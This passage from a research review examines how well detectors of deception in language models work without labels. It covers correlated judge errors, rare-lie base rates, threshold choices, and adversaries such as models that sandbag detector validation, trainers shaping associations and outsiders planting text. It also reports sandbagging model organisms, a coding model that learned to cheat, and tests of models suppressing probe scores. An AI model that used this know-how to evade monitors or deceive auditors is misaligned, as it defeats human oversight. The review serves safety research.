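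Parisi and colleagues consider a related case, in which some of the classifiers form a "cartel" that predicts a different target while the rest predict the truth. The covariances then show two patterns instead of one. Seeing two patterns would tell researchers that their detectors disagree about the target, but they would need other evidence to decide which pattern is deception.

There is little data on how often detectors of deception share errors, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for AI judges choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

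10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Three stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on the main benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the same formula they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of strong judges and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six strong ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although it did not produce the most accurate majority vote.

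If similar detectors tend to make the same errors, agreement between different kinds of method should count for more than agreement between similar ones. A Jacobian-lens readout, a probe and a natural language autoencoder all read the same activations, whereas an AI judge can use the transcript alone. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. A judge labelling lies could likewise miss a false statement if it would make the same error.

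The calculation can still be useful despite these problems. In a simulation of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but they were still much better than those obtained by treating a single imperfect test as the truth. The covariance between two detectors can also reveal a failure. If lies are reasonably common and the covariance is close to zero, at least one of the detectors is probably not detecting lies. This check loses power when lies are rare, because even two perfect detectors have a covariance of only about 0.0001 if one transcript in 10,000 contains a lie.

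### What rare lies do to a good detector

Rarity also limits what an alarm means. Suppose that a model lies in one statement out of 10,000, and that a detector catches 90 percent of lies and flags 1 percent of honest statements. In a million statements there are 100 lies, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest statements. The share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 percent.

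An investigator would have to read about 112 flagged statements to find one lie, instead of 10,000. The detector could therefore still be useful for choosing which statements to review, but no single alarm should be treated as proof. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a detector had reached that rate, researchers would need to see no false alarms in roughly 33,000 honest statements, far more than most of the experiments described so far have used.

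A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent, both detectors will flag 81 of the lies and about 100 honest statements, so 45 percent of the statements flagged by both will be lies. But if the second detector also flags half of the first one's false alarms, both will flag about 5,000 honest statements, and only 1.6 percent of the statements flagged by both will be lies.

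When lies are this rare, researchers can estimate a detector's false alarm rate without labels by measuring how often it flags ordinary statements. In the example, the detector flags 1.009 percent of all statements, which is almost exactly its false alarm rate. The estimate is valid only for the kind of text measured, and it does not measure how many lies the detector misses.

Small errors in setting the threshold can greatly change a probe's measured detection rate. Cooney reproduced Apollo's probe and found that the published code did not match the published method. The method set the threshold for 1 percent false alarms using the average score of each reply, but the code used individual token scores pooled from all the replies. After Cooney corrected this, the share of deceptive role-play replies that the probe caught fell from 96 to 73.2 percent, even though the direction had not changed.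 Reports of a detection rate should therefore state how the researchers chose the threshold and what kind of honest text they used.

### A test for each method

The most useful check depends on what a method assumes. The table gives the assumption each family of methods relies on most and the test most likely to show that it is false.

| Method family | Main assumption | Test most likely to expose a failure |
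|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs | Truth is the most prominent property that differs between the two answers | Add a character's opinion or a random word to the prompts, and check whether the direction follows it instead of the facts |
| Instruction pairs | A model told to deceive is in much the same internal state as one that deceives by itself | Keep the deceptive instruction fixed and compare lies with truthful answers, then try models with checked beliefs |
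| Word seeds | The chosen words appear when the model itself is deceiving or recognises a test | Use transcripts in which someone else deceives or the text is openly fictional, and compare the scores with those of unrelated words |
| Clustering | Deception is one of the largest differences in the data | Match the texts for topic, length and format, then reduce the deceptive share to 1 percent or less |
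| Learned features and descriptions | A feature's name, or a description that allows good reconstruction, is also true | Use models with a known hidden belief, and check whether the reading changes when the activation comes from a model without that belief |
| Perturbation search | A small internal change can release a hidden ability or behaviour | Try models with known locks spread over many layers, and apply the same search to ordinary models |

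## What changes if the model or its trainer wants the search to fail?

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, such as a benchmark's format coinciding with test recognition, or prompts for lies being longer than those for honest answers. Researchers can usually expose an accident by varying the data, because it is unlikely to affect every check in the same way. They can't safely assume this when the model, its trainer or an outsider benefits from the failure.

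### Which assumptions each adversary removes

A model may behave differently while researchers are validating a detector. The detector's threshold and error rates apply to real use only if the model's internal states are similar during validation and real use. Cooney calls this problem "detector evaluation sandbagging" and knew of no study that had examined it directly for lie detection. Researchers could use an evaluation-awareness reading to check whether the model had detected that it was being tested, but they would first have to validate that reading on the same model.

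A trainer, or someone who supplies training data, may have shaped the associations that a method depends on, so the search could fail even if the model has no strategy of its own. A word seed relies on "fake" having the associations inside the model that ordinary text gave it, and an instruction pair relies on the same for "deceptive". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that training can change which words a readout contains. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the readouts even when nobody interrupted.

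The model also became more honest. On a test about fabricated software bugs, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing the directions for 176 related words raised it to 0.22. The new words therefore reflected a real change in behaviour. An auditor who sees only such words in another model has to assume that they also reflect a real change in its behaviour, which is harder to justify if the auditor has no reason to trust the trainer.

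An outsider may control the text that the detector scores, such as by writing an email or a web page that the model reads. The detector must then separate the model's own state from the content of the text. Counting the word "fake" could not separate the two for the search results that an auditor planted for Claude Opus 4.5. If a direction tracked what a human reader would think rather than what the model believes, its score would depend on the outsider's text. An outsider could cause false alarms as well as missed lies.

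The table gives the main assumption that each method family loses in each case.

| Method family | The model behaves differently during validation | A trainer or data supplier has shaped its associations | An outsider controls the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs | The direction tracks the same thing in real use as on the test questions | Truth is the most prominent property that fits the logical rule | Nothing else in the text varies with the answer |
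| Instruction pairs | Deception on request resembles deception in real use | "Honest" and "deceptive" have their usual internal effects | The score reflects the model's intention, not deception in the text |
| Word seeds | The chosen words appear in real use as they did in tests | The words have their usual connections | The words describe the model's own conduct or situation |
| Clustering | The sample includes the behaviour of interest | Deception forms a distinct group | The groups reflect differences in the model, not in what people send it |
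| Learned features and descriptions | Names and readings that were right in tests stay right | Whatever produces the description does not share the model's distortions | The description is about the model's state, not the text |
| Perturbation search | The model's response to a disturbance is the same in tests and real use | A small internal change can release a hidden ability | The test questions and answer key are sound |

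Outsiders have the least influence over perturbation search, because the evaluator normally writes the questions. A method may still work when one of its assumptions no longer holds, but its earlier successes then provide little evidence that it will.

### Models told to suppress a signal

Open models not trained to hide anything seem to be poor at hiding from a probe on request. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested eight such models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They trained six monitors for each model, including one for deceptiveness and one for truthfulness. In each session, they told the model to raise or lower a monitor's score on a sentence that the monitor flagged. They inserted the sentence as the model's reply so that the model could not change the wording, and showed the model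 the resulting score after each of 20 turns. In control sessions, they showed it random scores instead.

Averaged over the monitors, no model lowered its score as instructed. Only Qwen3.5-27B moved its score in the instructed direction, by about one point out of 100, and it did so by raising the score. Letting the models reason before each sentence had no lasting effect in any of them. However, scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. A threshold that suits short conversations may therefore fail in long ones even when nobody is trying to defeat it.

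The evidence is limited even for untrained models. The monitors for deceptiveness were the least accurate, with AUCs as low as 0.71, and Baldelli and colleagues do not rule out that larger models could do better. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simple copying task, most of 25 open models could return a neutral concept such as bread to the level it has when nobody mentions it, and monitors mostly missed it at that level. The models didn't need the concept for the task, so this doesn't show that they could hide a concept they were using.

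Neither experiment gives any guarantee about trained models, because training changes a model's weights and an instruction does not. Both studies acknowledge that training pressure can reduce what activation monitors detect.

### Why success on model organisms does not limit the failure rate

Suppose a detector catches all 60 lies in a test. If its true miss rate were 5 percent, it would do this with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. Researchers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 5 percent. But this holds only if the 60 lies are independent and representative of the lies the detector will face later.

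Lies from one model are rarely independent. If the 60 lies came from three model organisms, and the detector tended to catch either all or none of each model's lies, the test would be closer to three cases than to 60. The upper limit on the miss rate would then be 63 percent. Taylor and colleagues' auditing games contained four sandbagging models. A detector that caught all four would still have an upper limit of 53 percent, even for new models from the same red team. Taylor and colleagues accordingly say their games cannot provide statistical guarantees.

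More test models would lower this limit, but they wouldn't make future cases resemble the test. Suppose the miss rate on model organisms really is 5 percent, but one future lie in ten comes from a model whose deception the detector cannot register. The overall miss rate is then

(0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 100) = 14.5 percent,

and no number of ordinary test cases would reveal the difference. An adversary makes this worse by not choosing cases at random. If a trainer has selected a model because a detector misses its lies, the detector's average performance on other models is irrelevant.

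Smith and colleagues explain that success would carry over only if some consistent internal mechanism were active whenever the model deceives. Their extreme counterexample is a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. An observer might classify some of the replies as strategic deception, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the rest. Their more realistic comparison is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. The program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because its general search for good moves produces each one.

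Deception in a capable model could similarly be a pattern in its behaviour with no internal feature of its own. Model organisms can't settle this, because researchers usually train the behaviour into them directly. Szablewski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the usual training methods make hidden behaviour unrealistically easy to find. Cooney adds that red teams have much less computing power and data than the developers of frontier models, so detection may be harder in practice than in these tests.

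### Protective practices and their costs

Fixing the analysis in advance means writing down the layer, wording, threshold and word list before seeing any results. These choices can greatly affect the result for a single model. Cooney trained the Did-You-Lie probe with three versions of its follow-up question, which asked either whether the model had lied, whether it had been honest or whether its answer was truthful. The median scores across models were similar, but on Gemma 2 9B the balanced accuracies were 0.70, 0.66 and 0.79, so a researcher who chose the wording after seeing the results could report the highest score.

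Making many comparisons creates the same risk. Baldelli and colleagues tested eight models on six monitors, with and without telling them what the score measured. That makes 96 combinations, of which two or three would pass a 95 percent test in the instructed direction by chance. They therefore trust only effects that are large, last over many turns and remain after averaging over the monitors. A fixed plan may specify a bad layer, and researchers who notice a better one need fresh data to test it. A plan also only stops researchers from misleading themselves, so it doesn't help if the model behaves differently during the test.

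Holding some methods and word lists back makes it harder for a trainer to prepare for them. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes the hope of using interpretability as a "test set", which developers would keep out of training and use only for audits. However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the work. Anthropic's researchers published all 28 tokens that they removed in the blackmail experiment, so others can repeat the experiment or criticise the list. A method held back should also rest on a different assumption from the published ones, because a private list of synonyms for "fake" relies on much the same connections as the published list.

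Keeping detectors out of training is a stricter rule. It is based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) applies this principle to probes. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who says developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the techniques they use to analyse how the model produced it. Following this rule gives up a possible way to correct how a model reaches its answers, and both posts on training with model internals defend exploring that approach, at least under some conditions.

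The rule also leaves a gap, because developers can use a detector to select models without training on it. Suppose half of 100 candidate models are deceptive, and a detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest ones. Five deceptive and 45 honest models pass. If the developer releases only models that pass, one in ten will be deceptive instead of one in two. But the detector has missed every deceptive model that is released, so running the same test again would not find them. The developer would need a method that played no part in the selection. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* concludes that detection should look for behavioural evidence, or use methods that are robust enough, and cheap enough to run, for developers to iterate against.

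Comparing a model with earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) can show when a reading changed. In the coding model that learned to cheat, deception words first appeared after training on documents about cheating, which suggests that the documents introduced them. The words became more frequent after reinforcement learning and less frequent after safety training. The decrease could mean that the disposition weakened or only that the readout picked up less of it.

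Ordinary training changes readouts too. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of a user who mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. As the base model processed this message, its readout included words such as "pain" and "feels", whereas the readout of the version trained as an assistant included "unsafe" and "dangerous". An auditor would have to sort through many harmless changes of this kind. The developer has to store and share the checkpoints, so the practice offers little protection against a dishonest developer. It also can't reveal an association already present in the earliest checkpoint.

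If a separate team builds the test models, a detector's designers can't choose, even unintentionally, test cases that suit it. In the games run by Taylor and colleagues, a referee made sure that each sandbagging model scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with its password than without it, and that harmless models stayed within five points of the originals. These rules made the labels reliable. The red team also gave models odd but harmless habits, which exposed false alarms that a detector's designers might never have looked for.

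The games were labour-intensive, with the blue team allowed 280 person-hours to examine ten models. The rules also barred the red team from training models against detectors that read activations, so the games left out the hardest case. Several methods looked promising after the teams had shared the answers, but Taylor and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence that the blue team could have won with them.

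### What a quiet detector is worth

Cooney concludes that current lie detectors may help an audit but cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs. Moderate accuracy is enough to help an audit, even if a detector picks up general misbehaviour rather than lying. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* likewise criticises the idea, which its author once held, that studying a model's internals is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

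There is a good case for the weak hope when models are unprepared, meaning that nobody has shaped them to defeat the detector and they behave the same way during validation as in use. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of being deceptive, and uses a detector that catches 80 percent of unprepared deceptive models and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. The table shows how the result should change the auditor's estimate if some deceptive models are prepared and never set off the detector.

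| Share of deceptive models that are prepared | Chance of deception after no alarm | Chance of deception after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 64% |
| Half | 6.6% | 47% |
| All | 10.5% | 0% |

The absence of an alarm is useful evidence of honesty if no deceptive models are prepared to evade the search. If all of them are, the absence of an alarm is not evidence of honesty, and every alarm is false. If only some are, an alarm can still justify an investigation, provided that no outsider is causing false alarms.

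Much of the disagreement is therefore about what share of deceptive models would be prepared for the search. No experiment has measured this share, and it can't be inferred from the detector's output. A low estimate is reasonable for a current open model whose developer has no motive to hide anything. For a highly capable model that may recognise an audit, or one from a trainer the auditor doesn't trust, the share could be close to one, in which case no result from a label-free method is enough to rule out deception.
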